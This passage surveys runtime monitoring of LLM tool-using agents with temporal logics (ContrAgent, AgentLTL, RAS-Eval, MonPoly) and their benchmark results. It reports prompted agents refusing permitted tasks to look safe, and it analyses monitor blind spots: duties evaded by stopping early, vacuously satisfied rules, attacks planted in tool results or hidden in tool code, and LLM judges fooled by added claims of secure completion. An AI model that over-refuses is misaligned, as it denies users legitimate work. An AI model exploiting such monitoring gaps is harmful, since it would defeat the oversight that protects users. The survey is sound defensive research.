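Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only halt a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, prove that a monitor can enforce more policies, including some obligations, if it can also suppress actions and insert its own. In the shop, such a monitor could hold back the payment until the agent has written the notice, then release both in the right order. This fails if the notice has to quote a transaction number that exists only after the payment. In that case, the monitor could send a standard notice itself.

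Another solution is to make ending the run an action that the monitor can refuse. If *end* is a proposition, the formula

G(refund → (¬end W notice))

forbids the agent to end the run while it owes a notice. This is a safety property, because any violation is complete at the moment of the forbidden *end*. ContrAgent is less strict. When a session ends, it sends the agent a message about each open duty and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act. MENTOR does refuse to end the run, but only up to a preset number of calls. None of these methods can force a model to write the notice, and no monitor can refuse a crash.

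A deadline makes an overdue notice visible before the run ends. The strictest deadline is the next action. Under G(refund → X notice), ContrAgent asks for the notice right after the refund and rejects any other call. A deadline of three actions would be

G(refund → X(notice ∨ X(notice ∨ X notice))).

A monitor can now block the third call after the refund unless that call is a notice or one has already been sent since the refund. But the agent can still violate the rule by stopping early, because the rule uses the strong next operator. With the weak operator WX, a monitor that halts the run can enforce the rule, but a run that stops right after the refund complies even though the customer never gets a notice.

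Deadlines in minutes are harder to enforce than deadlines in actions because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can stop a program but not time. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues make this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare a safety property that forbids logins for three time units after a failure with one that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can enforce the ban by blocking logins, but it can't enforce the delivery deadline because it can't stop the clock tick that violates it. For the same reason, the shop's monitor could enforce "no second refund within an hour", but if the rule were "a notice within an hour", it could only report a missing notice when the hour was up.

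### Counters and amounts of money

An automaton has finitely many states, so it can't count without limit. ContrAgent therefore does the arithmetic separately. Before each proposed call, it updates its counters, compares the relevant numbers with their limits and passes only the true-or-false results to the formula. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after an approval, *refund* is true and *amount ≤ 42* is false. The call would permanently violate the cap, so ContrAgent blocks it.

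The cap applies to each refund separately, so an agent could still pay out $80 in two refunds of $40. The published list of ContrAgent's tests includes counts of tool calls and tokens used, but no running total of an argument such as the refund amount, so limiting the total directly would need a new counter. The shop could instead limit the number of refunds. With G(number of refunds ≤ 2) and the $42 cap, the total can't exceed $84.

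When ContrAgent blocks a call, it also reverses that call's counter updates. Otherwise, a blocked third refund would leave the count at three, the rule G(number of refunds ≤ 2) would be false at every later position, and the agent could make no further calls.

### Duties that are impossible only in combination

ContrAgent runs one checker per contract, so it can report which contract failed. To find contradictions between contracts, it tests whether any trace can satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees in the library together. For example, the test would detect that F notice in one contract contradicts G ¬notice in another. It also detects numerical contradictions, such as requiring a count to be both at most five and above seven. If no trace satisfies everything, ContrAgent lists all the smallest sets of contracts that contradict each other. It doesn't count a set as a conflict if the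 assumptions alone are contradictory, because those contracts never apply together.

This test misses duties that become impossible only after certain events. Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011) give a shipping example in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*. A vessel may travel by engine or sail, but not both, and a vessel that moors must travel by engine at some point before or after. An empty trace satisfies both rules, so a test for a single compliant trace finds no conflict.

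Suppose the trace is *moored*, *sailing*. The rule against using both sail and engine is currently satisfied, and the mooring rule is currently violated because the vessel hasn't used an engine. Neither verdict is permanent, but no continuation can satisfy both rules, so together they are permanently violated.

Separate checkers for the two rules would allow the vessel to sail. ContrAgent has the same limitation, so it would also allow the refund in the earlier example, where the receipt and closure rules conflict.

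Maggi and colleagues show that a hidden conflict of this kind always includes at least one rule that is currently violated, because if every rule were satisfied, the run could stop there and comply with all of them. Separate checkers are therefore enough for a library of safety properties, which fits Schneider's finding that several halting monitors together enforce the conjunction of their policies. A library that contains duties also needs a joint check.

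Their solution uses one automaton for the whole set of rules, which also records the verdict on each rule, and an algorithm that finds the smallest sets of conflicting rules. The automaton can become very large, since twenty rules with two states each can produce more than a million states.

Putting the conflicting rules into one ContrAgent contract might not help. ContrAgent reports a permanent violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false", and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen later than the first bad prefix. A program that only simplifies formulas step by step may not reduce the contradiction F receipt ∧ G ¬receipt to "false".

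### What the benchmarks found

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, using contract libraries that a language model drafted and people inspected. They report no separate results for duties such as the notice, so it is unclear how often an agent acts on a reminder. Xiao and Liu list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and the ContrAgent code grew out of that company's open-source software.

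ContrAgent could intervene in live runs in only one of the four tests. That test used SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains and is not the industrial SOP-Bench from the MENTOR evaluation. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks per domain, with three trials. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were correctly blocked.

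| Setting | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompted agent and the judging model achieved their safety partly by refusing permitted requests, and they did this more often with longer procedures. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate stayed at 77% or above for every length. In healthcare, its success rate fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again when told that ContrAgent had blocked its call. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent's safety was still 98%, but its success rate fell to 68%.

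Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models. ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, but it caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the library doesn't contain. The 55% figure is hard to reconcile with the live test, where safety for the same model was 98%. If ContrAgent had missed the same share of violations there, safety would have been about 69%. The recorded violations were probably of a different kind from those in the live test.

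The second benchmark, AgentDojo, plants an attacker's instructions in tool results such as emails. ContrAgent's contracts block a call if its target, such as a payment recipient, came from a tool result and isn't legitimate for the task. On recorded runs by 22 models, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. A second library reached 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues had derived it from the attacks they tested it on.

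For GPT-4o, the first library reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools reduced attack success to 6.8% with the same task completion. A classifier reduced it to 8.0% but cut completion to 41.9%. ContrAgent was faster, taking 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with about 500 for the filter and 50 for the classifier. Across the four benchmarks, its median check took between 0.04 and 0.6 milliseconds on a laptop.

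R-Judge tests whether a system can recognise unsafe behaviour in 571 recorded interactions. ContrAgent was right about 97% of the interactions it flagged and found 87% of the unsafe ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 91.8%, above GPT-4o's 74.4% and the human baseline of about 89%. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher. The interactions ContrAgent missed depended on the meaning of text, which its tests can't assess.

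Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded customer-service runs from τ²-bench against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 solved 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks in all four attempts. When they also required every attempt to follow the rules, all three figures fell to zero. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%, so most of the drop came from a breach that probably did customers little harm. o4-mini made a more consequential error in 46% of its successful telecom runs, taking an action before looking up the customer's data usage.

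## Whole procedures as sets of ordering rules

If only runs without any violation count, one minor rule can decide the result, as it did for Claude 3.7 on τ²-bench. A graded score avoids this by taking into account how many rules a run breaks and how important they are. Elkoussy and Perez built AgentLTL around such a score. In AgentLTL, a procedure is a set of rules with weights, and

compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules ÷ weight of all rules).

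The rules for their benchmark come in six layers:

| Layer | What a rule requires | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent calls the prescribed tool and not the alternative | 2 |
| 2. Given arguments | Some call uses the arguments that follow from the prompt | 1.5 |
| 3. Sequence | The whole list of calls occurs in order, possibly with other calls in between | 4 |
| 4. Pairs | One particular call comes before another | 3 |
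| 5. Counts | The agent calls a tool exactly so many times, or never | 3 |
| 6. Exact arguments | A call has exactly the right arguments, including values computed along the way | 1 |

The logic doesn't determine these weights. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments the lowest weight because one early arithmetic error can make all later arguments wrong.

### Scoring runs by hand

In one task, the agent gets a list of numbers from tool_a, processes each even number with tool_b and each odd number with tool_c, and adds up the results with tool_d. If the list is 8, 2 and 46, all the numbers are even, so the correct run is a b b b d. The published example has six rules with a total weight of 17:

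- The agent calls tool_a (2).
- The agent calls tool_d (2).
- tool_a comes before tool_d (3).
- tool_b comes before tool_d (4).
- At least three calls go to tool_b or tool_c (3).
- At least three calls go to tool_b (3).

| Run | Weight of violated rules | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| a b b b d | 0 | 17/17 = 1.00 |
| a b b d | 3 + 3 | 11/17 = 0.65 |
| a d b b b | 4 | 13/17 = 0.76 |
| a b d b b | 0 | 17/17 = 1.00 |
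| a d | 4 + 3 + 3 | 7/17 = 0.41 |
| no calls | 17 | 0/17 = 0.00 |

The run a b b d skips one number. This single mistake violates two rules, so it incurs a larger penalty than calling tool_d before there is anything to add up.

The run a b d b b gets the full score of 1.00 although the agent calls tool_d when only one number is ready. The ordering rules compare only the first call of each tool, and the first tool_b call comes before tool_d. AgentLTL has another predicate that can require the third tool_b call to come before tool_d. The six rules also don't check arguments, so an agent that processed the number 8 three times would score 1.00. It would still get the right answer, because tool_b returns 11 for every number in this task.

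A weighted score can also hide a serious violation. One of the benchmark's larger rule sets has a total weight of 46.5, so breaking one branching rule still leaves a score of 0.96. Elkoussy and Perez, for example, consider a clinical agent's run incorrect if the agent skips a required check for contraindications, even if its recommendation is right. A drafter needs a separate pass-or-fail result for a rule like that, or for the identity check in a shop.

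### How a formula can lose the order of two calls

Elkoussy and Perez use the formula G(search → F cite) to require a citation after every search. The formula has this meaning if *search* is true only at the positions where the agent searches. But their appendix defines Called(search) as true if a search occurs anywhere in the trace. The evaluation algorithm tests such predicates over the whole trace, whatever position it has reached, so Called(search) has the same value at every position.

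Suppose the agent cites a source first and searches afterwards:

1. The trace contains a search, so Called(search) is true at positions 1 and 2.
2. It also contains a citation, so Called(cite) is true at both positions.
3. F Called(cite) is therefore true at position 2, although no citation follows the search.
4. The formula is true of the run.

Under this definition, the formula only requires that a run with a search also contains a citation, in either order.

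The appendix is not entirely consistent, because it defines the temporal operators over the rest of the trace from the current position, and a worked example looks for a call in those remainders. If Called also covered only the rest of the trace, the citation rule would work. At the last search, a citation would still have to lie ahead. Other rule shapes would fail all the same:

| Formula | Run | Tested at each position | Tested over the whole trace | Tested over the rest of the trace |
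|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(search → F cite) | cite, search | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| ¬read W authenticate | read, authenticate | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| G(short → G ¬flight) | flight, short | accepts | rejects | rejects |

In the second row, the authentication comes after position 1, so Called(authenticate) is already true at position 1 and the precedence rule is satisfied before the agent has authenticated anyone. In the third row, the short distance also comes after position 1, so the ban on flights starts too early.

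A drafter can avoid the problem by using AgentLTL's open predicates, which are custom tests that take the current position as an input. If the search predicate is true only at positions where the call is a search, and the cite predicate only where it is a citation, G(search → F cite) has its usual meaning again.

The benchmark results probably don't depend on this, because the benchmark's six layers use predicates such as Before, which compare positions directly and need no temporal operator. The benchmark therefore does little to test AgentLTL's temporal formulas.

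### What the models got wrong

The benchmark has twelve templates for procedures with loops, branches, lists and combinations of these. The tools have meaningless names and do fixed integer arithmetic, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. Each template has five difficulty levels, and correct runs contain between 2 and 50 calls. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models, with 360 runs per model in each of three settings:

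- No enforcement: AgentLTL only scores the finished run.
- Block-and-warn: AgentLTL blocks a violating call and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged.
- Soft-block: AgentLTL blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Without enforcement, all seven models did worst on the sequence layer. They satisfied 11% to 69% of its rules, compared with 86% to 98% of the rules on counts. The sequence layer is also the strictest, because one missing call out of 50 violates its rule. But the pair rules, which divide the order into smaller parts, were the second weakest layer for every model, with pass rates from 14% to 81%, and accounted for 55% to 77% of the lost weight.

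The table shows the average compliance score and, after the slash, the share of correct answers.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 / 33% | 0.717 / 30% | 0.623 / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 / 51% | 0.961 / 91% | 0.877 / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 / 43% | 0.829 / 40% | 0.799 / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 / 56% | 0.867 / 79% | 0.530 / 33% |
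| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 99% | 0.896 / 84% | 0.937 / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 94% | 0.823 / 71% | 0.739 / 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 83% | 0.891 / 77% | 0.724 / 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, but it raised the share of correct answers for only two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their gains lifted the average by about two percentage points, even though the other five models gave fewer correct answers. Soft-block reduced correct answers for all seven. It produced the lowest compliance score for three models, although the paper's text says four.

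Without enforcement, some models also scored well on correctness or compliance but not both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but satisfied only 15% of the sequence rules. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score but got fewer than half of the answers right.

### Why blocking lowered some scores

DeepSeek-V4-Flash satisfied 65% of the branching rules on its own and 21% with soft-block. The rate fell mainly because a run that AgentLTL has ended can't make its remaining calls, so it also violates the rules that require them.

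With block-and-warn, the strongest models followed the sequence rules more often but did worse on almost everything else. Qwen3.5-397B satisfied 62% of the sequence rules without enforcement and 78% with it, but its pass rate fell from 100% to 93% for given arguments and from nearly 100% to 87% for branching. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 showed the same pattern. The models rarely repeated a blocked call (0.2% to 4.1% of the time, depending on the layer), so a mistaken block would usually have made them give up a correct call.

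Some of the blocks may have been mistaken. By the paper's definition, AgentLTL is allowed to block a call only if it completes a bad prefix. A sequence rule, as the appendix defines it, has no bad prefixes. Other calls may come between the listed ones, so an agent that starts with tool_d can still work through the whole list afterwards. A rule that requires some call with a given argument has none either. Yet the layers for these two kinds of rule caused 92% of the roughly 135,000 interventions under block-and-warn. The pair layer, whose rules do have bad prefixes, caused none.

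The rules in combination justified some of these blocks. If another rule allows exactly one tool_d call, an agent that makes that call too early can no longer comply. Still, the program seems to apply a stricter test than the published definition, which would hurt models that had found a workable order of their own. Elkoussy and Perez don't explain in general when enforcement helps or hurts. They also point out that stopping a real transaction halfway can itself do damage, which tests with arithmetic tools can't show.

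### Training a small model on the score

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, by having it attempt each task 16 times and reinforcing the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward was

0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × e^(−d),

where d is the distance from a reference run. An extra call, a missing call or a wrong tool adds 1 to the distance, and a right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. A run with one extra call and one wrong argument has d = 1.5, which makes the last factor about 0.22.

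The 300 training tasks came from 15 simplified templates, most of them with three to seven calls. The model improved on all the tests:

| Test | Tasks | Correct answers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| Two procedures left out of training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Trained procedures, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
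| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had made many calls without getting anywhere.

The gain with new tool names is good evidence that the model didn't just memorise names. The evidence that it can handle new kinds of procedure is weaker. Elkoussy and Perez emphasise the benchmark procedures with no counterpart in training, but these come from a single template, on which correct answers rose from 13% to 47%. After training, the model still solved none of the tasks that combine nested loops with branches. On a simpler nested-loop procedure, its correct answers fell from six out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the earlier success to short runs that happened to satisfy permissive rules, but this doesn't explain why six of the answers were correct.

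The experiment used one small model and synthetic arithmetic tools, so its results may not carry over to larger models or to tools that fail and return ambiguous data. The paper also reports no training run without the compliance term, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rules rather than from rewarding correct answers and similarity to the reference run.

### When one correct run becomes the rule

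AgentLTL's benchmark generates its rules from a reference run, so the rules can reject other correct runs. If the list in the earlier task is 8, 3 and 46, the reference run is a b c b d. An agent that processes the even numbers first makes the calls a b b c d. The sum is the same, but the sequence rule rejects the run. That is correct if the procedure requires the agent to follow the order of the list, but wrong if it only requires the agent to process every number. Five independent calls to five different tools can be made in 120 correct orders, and a sequence rule copied from one run accepts only one of them.

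A rule copied from the reference run is safe only if every correct run satisfies it. The rule that tool_d comes last is safe because tool_d requires the other tools' results, and so is an order that the policy prescribes, such as approval before refund. A rule that fixes the order of two unrelated calls is unsafe, because a correct run could make them in either order. Rules that fix the exact number of calls are also unsafe, because they forbid an agent from repeating a harmless lookup or retrying after a lost connection.

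Elkoussy and Perez report that models often bundled calls into one step where the procedure lists them one after another. They treat this as a shortcut, but bundling does no harm if neither call needs the other's result. Such bundling may explain part of the gap between how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers and how well it follows the order.

Rules can also come from the agent's instructions. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, an AI-powered tool that extracts rules from prompts, and uses those rules to evaluate 424 runs from τ²-bench. Such rules don't depend on what happened to occur in a particular run, though the extraction can introduce its own errors.

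*RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025) is a benchmark for the security of tool-using agents. In its first version, people listed the tools needed for each of 80 tasks, and a run counted as complete only if it contained them in the listed order. A 2026 revision replaces these sequences with LTL formulas. A language model drafts the formulas from the task description, with the instruction to use "or" where several routes lead to the goal. The model then runs the task once, and if the run appears to succeed but violates a formula, the model reconsiders that formula.

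Even so, the researchers had to correct 128 of 956 formulas by hand, mainly because they were too strict. The generated formulas matched the checks of AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, in 84.5% of cases on whether the agent had completed the task and in 95.2% on whether an attack had succeeded. One cause of disagreement was again that some formulas required a particular sequence of steps. Forbidden effects are easier to specify because an effect such as leaking a password is a violation regardless of the steps before it.

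### Checking attacks with formulas

The revised RAS-Eval has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attack tasks, which the researchers used to test eight models in eight agent frameworks. Every attack has formulas that describe the attacker's goals, such as sending a secret file to an outside server, and the attack succeeds if the run satisfies any of them. A single formula can therefore decide the security result, whereas a single violation does not necessarily decide an AgentLTL score. For ordinary tasks, Fu and colleagues use a graded score, the unweighted share of satisfied formulas.

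RAS-Eval gives a call and its result separate positions. If the agent reads README.md and the file contains "hello", the run has four positions: the start (0), the call (1), the result (2) and the end (3). A program first tests every proposition at every position and replaces it with the times at which it is true. "The agent calls read" becomes t = 1, and "the result contains hello" becomes t = 2. nuXmv, a program that normally checks all possible runs of a system, then checks the formulas on this one run. Tying each proposition to its positions preserves the order of the calls, so a citation at t = 1 can't satisfy F cite at t = 3. The last position repeats forever because the infinite version of LTL needs a run that never ends.

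The trace also records changes to files while the agent works, which greatly affected how many successful attacks the formulas detected. One type of attack hides malicious code in a package of instructions that the user has installed. The formulas detected a successful attack in 94.5% of these runs with the full record, but in 20.0% when the researchers kept only the final state of the files, since an attack can delete or overwrite what it leaves behind. Another type hides the code inside a tool. For this type, the detected success rate fell from 100% to zero when the trace contained only tool calls and their results.

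The model usually can't see code inside a tool either. Instructions planted in tool results succeeded against GLM-5.2 in only 0.5% to 18% of runs, depending on the framework, but attacks hidden in a tool's code succeeded in at least 97%.

Fu and colleagues also compared the formulas with a language model acting as judge. They changed the text of recorded runs without changing what the agent had done, for example by adding a claim that it had completed the task securely. Across four such changes, the judge reversed its verdict on task completion at least once in 38.5% of runs and its verdict on security in 25.4%. The formulas' verdicts never changed because they don't depend on the added text, so a wrong formula would be just as stable. Checking the formulas took about 0.3 seconds per run, compared with 37 to 59 seconds for the judge.

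### Rules that hold because nothing happened

A formula is vacuously satisfied if it is true only because the situation it covers never arose. An agent that ignores the customer and stops breaks none of the refund shop's three rules, so its compliance score would be 1.00. The six rules for the arithmetic task avoid this by requiring certain calls, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

AgentLTL's grounding rule is more exposed. It requires every file, function or other identifier in the agent's answer to appear in the tool results:

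∀e ∈ entities(answer): e ∈ seen(trace).

The answer "I don't know" satisfies the rule because it contains no such names. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. One prompt only advised the models to consult the source code. A stricter prompt told them to use only what they had read during the run and to refuse if they couldn't find the answer. Only files the model had opened counted as evidence.

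| Model | Grounded answers, normal → strict prompt | Correct and grounded, normal → strict prompt | Refusals among grounded answers, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% → 55% | 3.4% → 4.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% → 4% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 92% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2% → 13% | 0.0% → 3.4% | 71% |

Judged by the rule alone, the strict prompt worked best for Gemma-4-31B, but most of the grounded answers it produced were refusals. A refusal is better than an invented file path, but the formula can't distinguish a refusal from a supported answer.

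Answers that contain names can also satisfy the rule and still be wrong. If the agent opens a file and wrongly names it as the location of a function, the path is in the trace, so the answer satisfies the rule. Nearly half of the answers by Qwen3.5-9B were grounded but wrong.

The remedy is to report separately whether the rule ever applied. For G(refund → O approved), a second formula, F refund, divides the compliant runs into those with an approved refund and those with no refund. Adding F refund to the rule itself would wrongly require every run to include a refund. For the grounding rule, the second test is whether the answer contains any names.

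Fu and colleagues use the secure completion rate for the same purpose. It is the share of a task the agent completed, set to zero if the attack succeeded. In the Hermes framework, attacks succeeded in 11.2% of runs with Mistral-Small-3.2 and 37.6% with GLM-5.2. But Mistral-Small-3.2 satisfied only 12.2% of the formulas for the tasks themselves, so there was often little for an attack to exploit. Its secure completion rate was 4.2%, compared with 50.0% for GLM-5.2.

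## Rules about particular people, objects and time windows

The formula G(refund → O approved) allows a refund after any earlier approval, even if the supervisor approved a different refund or gave the approval a month ago. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) can require a recent approval of the same refund, because its formulas can have variables for people and objects ("first-order") and time limits on temporal operators ("metric"). *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm for checking such formulas while a system runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses MFOTL to check thousands of recorded agent runs.

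### An approval for one object, valid for 24 hours

Suppose an agent tidies up a company's files, and a destructive action on an object needs an approval for that object within the past 24 hours. With time in hours, the rule is

G ∀o (destructive(o) → O[0,24] approved(o)).

- ∀o means "for every object o". Both occurrences of o in the brackets stand for the same object, so an approval for one folder doesn't cover another.
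- *destructive(o)* is true where the agent deletes, empties or overwrites o.
- O[0,24] approved(o) is true if o received an approval at the current position or an earlier one, and at most 24 hours have passed since then.

Every position now needs a timestamp. In the example below, a supervisor approves emptying two folders. The last column shows what a monitor has to store.

| Hour | Event | Verdict | Valid approvals and their age |
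|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supervisor approves Invoices | – | Invoices (0 h) |
| 3 | Agent empties Invoices | allowed | Invoices (3 h) |
| 5 | Agent empties Photos | violation, no approval for Photos | Invoices (5 h) |
| 20 | Supervisor approves Photos | – | Invoices (20 h), Photos (0 h) |
| 30 | Agent empties Photos | allowed | Photos (10 h) |
| 31 | Agent empties Invoices | violation, the approval is too old | Photos (11 h) |

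The approval for Invoices expires after hour 24, but the trace has no position at that time. In this reading of the logic, which *TEMPORA* (2025) calls pointwise, a monitor checks the system only when an event happens. This is enough for rules about actions. But if a rule prohibited leaving a door open for more than ten minutes, the monitor would detect a violation only at the next event.

### The same rule without variables or a clock

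If the company has only these two folders, propositional LTL can express part of the rule:

G(empty_invoices → O approved_invoices) ∧ G(empty_photos → O approved_photos).

Each approval still covers only its own folder, but the formula does not apply to folders created during the run. It also has no time limit. If the supervisor approves Invoices at hour 0, the trace is {approved_invoices}, {empty_invoices} whether the agent empties the folder at hour 12 or hour 48, so no LTL formula over these propositions can accept one run and reject the other.

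A drafter could add a proposition that is true while an approval is valid, but the time limit would then be in the code that evaluates the proposition. The drafter could instead add an hourly tick to the trace and count up to 24 ticks. *Towards Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) shows, for a related logic with discrete time, that formulas with time limits can be translated into formulas without them, although the result can be exponentially longer. For each folder, a checker would need 26 states, one for each approval age from 0 to 24 ticks and one for "no valid approval". Hourly ticks are also imprecise. If the supervisor approves a folder at 9:50, exactly 24 ticks have passed at both 9:45 and 9:55 the next day, but only 9:45 is within 24 hours of the approval.

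MFOTL avoids both problems. Its variables bind data across calls, much as Agent-C's rule ties an order to its owner and the freeze quantifier stores a final result. Its time limits use actual timestamps.

### How the monitor stores what it has seen

MonPoly is a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that it searches for violations, so its input is the negated rule without the outer G and ∀:

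destructive(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,24h] approved(o)

At each position, MonPoly reports every object that makes this formula true. In the example, it reports Photos at hour 5 and Invoices at hour 31, so an auditor knows which folder each violation concerns.

MonPoly keeps a table of approved objects and the age of each approval, like the last column above, so it doesn't reread the trace for each new event. When an event arrives, it adds the elapsed time to each age, deletes entries older than 24 hours and adds any new approval with age 0. The formula O[0,24] approved(o) is true exactly when o is in the table.

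Without a time limit, the monitor could never delete an approval. Basin and colleagues (2008) prove that the number of stored entries is at most polynomial in the number of different values seen so far, however long the run has been. The table stays at ten entries if an agent works with the same ten folders for a year, but keeps growing if the agent gets approval for a new folder every minute. The proof assumes a limit on how many positions can share a timestamp. If a formula refers to the future, the monitor has to store undecided positions until enough time has passed, and these would accumulate if the timestamps stopped advancing.

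*From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) also discusses first-order formulas for which every monitor's memory must grow. Amara and colleagues point out that even a deadline can require unlimited memory. If a notice must follow each refund within an hour, one notice satisfies the rule for all the refunds still waiting, so the monitor needs to remember only the oldest. If the notice must come between one and two hours after the refund, the monitor has to remember the time of every recent refund, and there may be any number of them.

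First-order monitors also can't always detect a bad prefix as soon as it occurs. An algorithm can always decide whether a trace is a bad prefix in propositional LTL, but Bauer and colleagues prove that this is undecidable for their first-order logic. MonPoly solves the easier problem of checking whether each position violates the formula, so it may not report a conflict between two rules as soon as compliance becomes impossible.

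### Which formulas MonPoly accepts

MonPoly's tables must be finite, so it can't list the infinitely many possible objects that satisfy NOT approved(o). In the rule above, destructive(o) keeps the table finite by limiting o to objects in the current call. Formulas whose structure guarantees finite tables are called safe-range formulas.

In one of the MonPoly paper's examples, a manager must approve every published report within six days. A drafter might search for violations with

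publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6d] approve(m, r).

MonPoly rejects this formula. If nobody has approved report r, the formula is true for every possible value of m, and there are infinitely many. The correct version is

publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6d] EXISTS m. approve(m, r).

Now r is the only free variable, and MonPoly can list the reports that lack an approval. Bauer and colleagues avoid infinite tables differently, by letting a quantifier range only over values in the current event, so their logic can't express a rule about all phone numbers missing from a contact list.

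MonPoly also requires a time limit on every operator that refers to the future, so it accepts "a notice within an hour of the refund" but not "a notice eventually". By default, it evaluates a log as if nothing happens after the log ends, so an outstanding duty counts as a violation.

MonPoly can also add up amounts, which ContrAgent's published tests for the refund shop could not do. In a fraud example, each user may withdraw at most $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports her with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60, which is allowed because no 30-day window contains both withdrawals. The formula has to include the position of each withdrawal, because MFOTL works with sets, which contain each item only once, and Alice's two identical withdrawals would otherwise count as one. *SoK* (2026), a survey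 of formal methods for checking information, points out that past-time LTL has no such arithmetic and recommends logics like MFOTL for rates over a moving window.

### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how much MFOTL rules could detect in existing benchmark data, without running an agent or language model. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, which contains planted instructions, and R-Judge, both among the benchmarks on which Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent. They also used STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

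The five generic rules cover destructive actions, disabling protection, payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Each requires an earlier approval, with no time limit. A program assigns calls to these classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name. One STAC run has the calls *search_db*, *read*, *confirm_for_deletion* and *delete*. The program ignores the first two and records the others as an approval and a destructive action. The approval comes first, so the run satisfies the rule. The rules don't compare the objects of the two calls, so any earlier approval in the run is enough.

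| Recorded runs | Runs with at least one violation |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs by GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe interactions | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe interactions | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

For STAC, the figure counts only violations at the final, harmful call. DejaVu, an independent monitor, and a formally verified version of MonPoly also found 347. All the monitors read the same converted log, so their agreement is evidence that the formula was evaluated correctly, but not that the program put each tool in the right class.

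The five generic rules are probably a large part of the reason for the low detection on R-Judge. Kekatos and colleagues attribute it to cases that depend on the meaning of text, such as bad advice, and argue that other rule-based checkers would do no better. But ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe interactions in the same benchmark, using contracts that could also examine arguments and results.

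The AgentDojo results varied greatly between the four types of task:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules flagged almost every successful attack, but also 19 of 24 benign runs. Successful attacks and benign runs both usually involve a payment. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules could select runs for human review but should not block calls.

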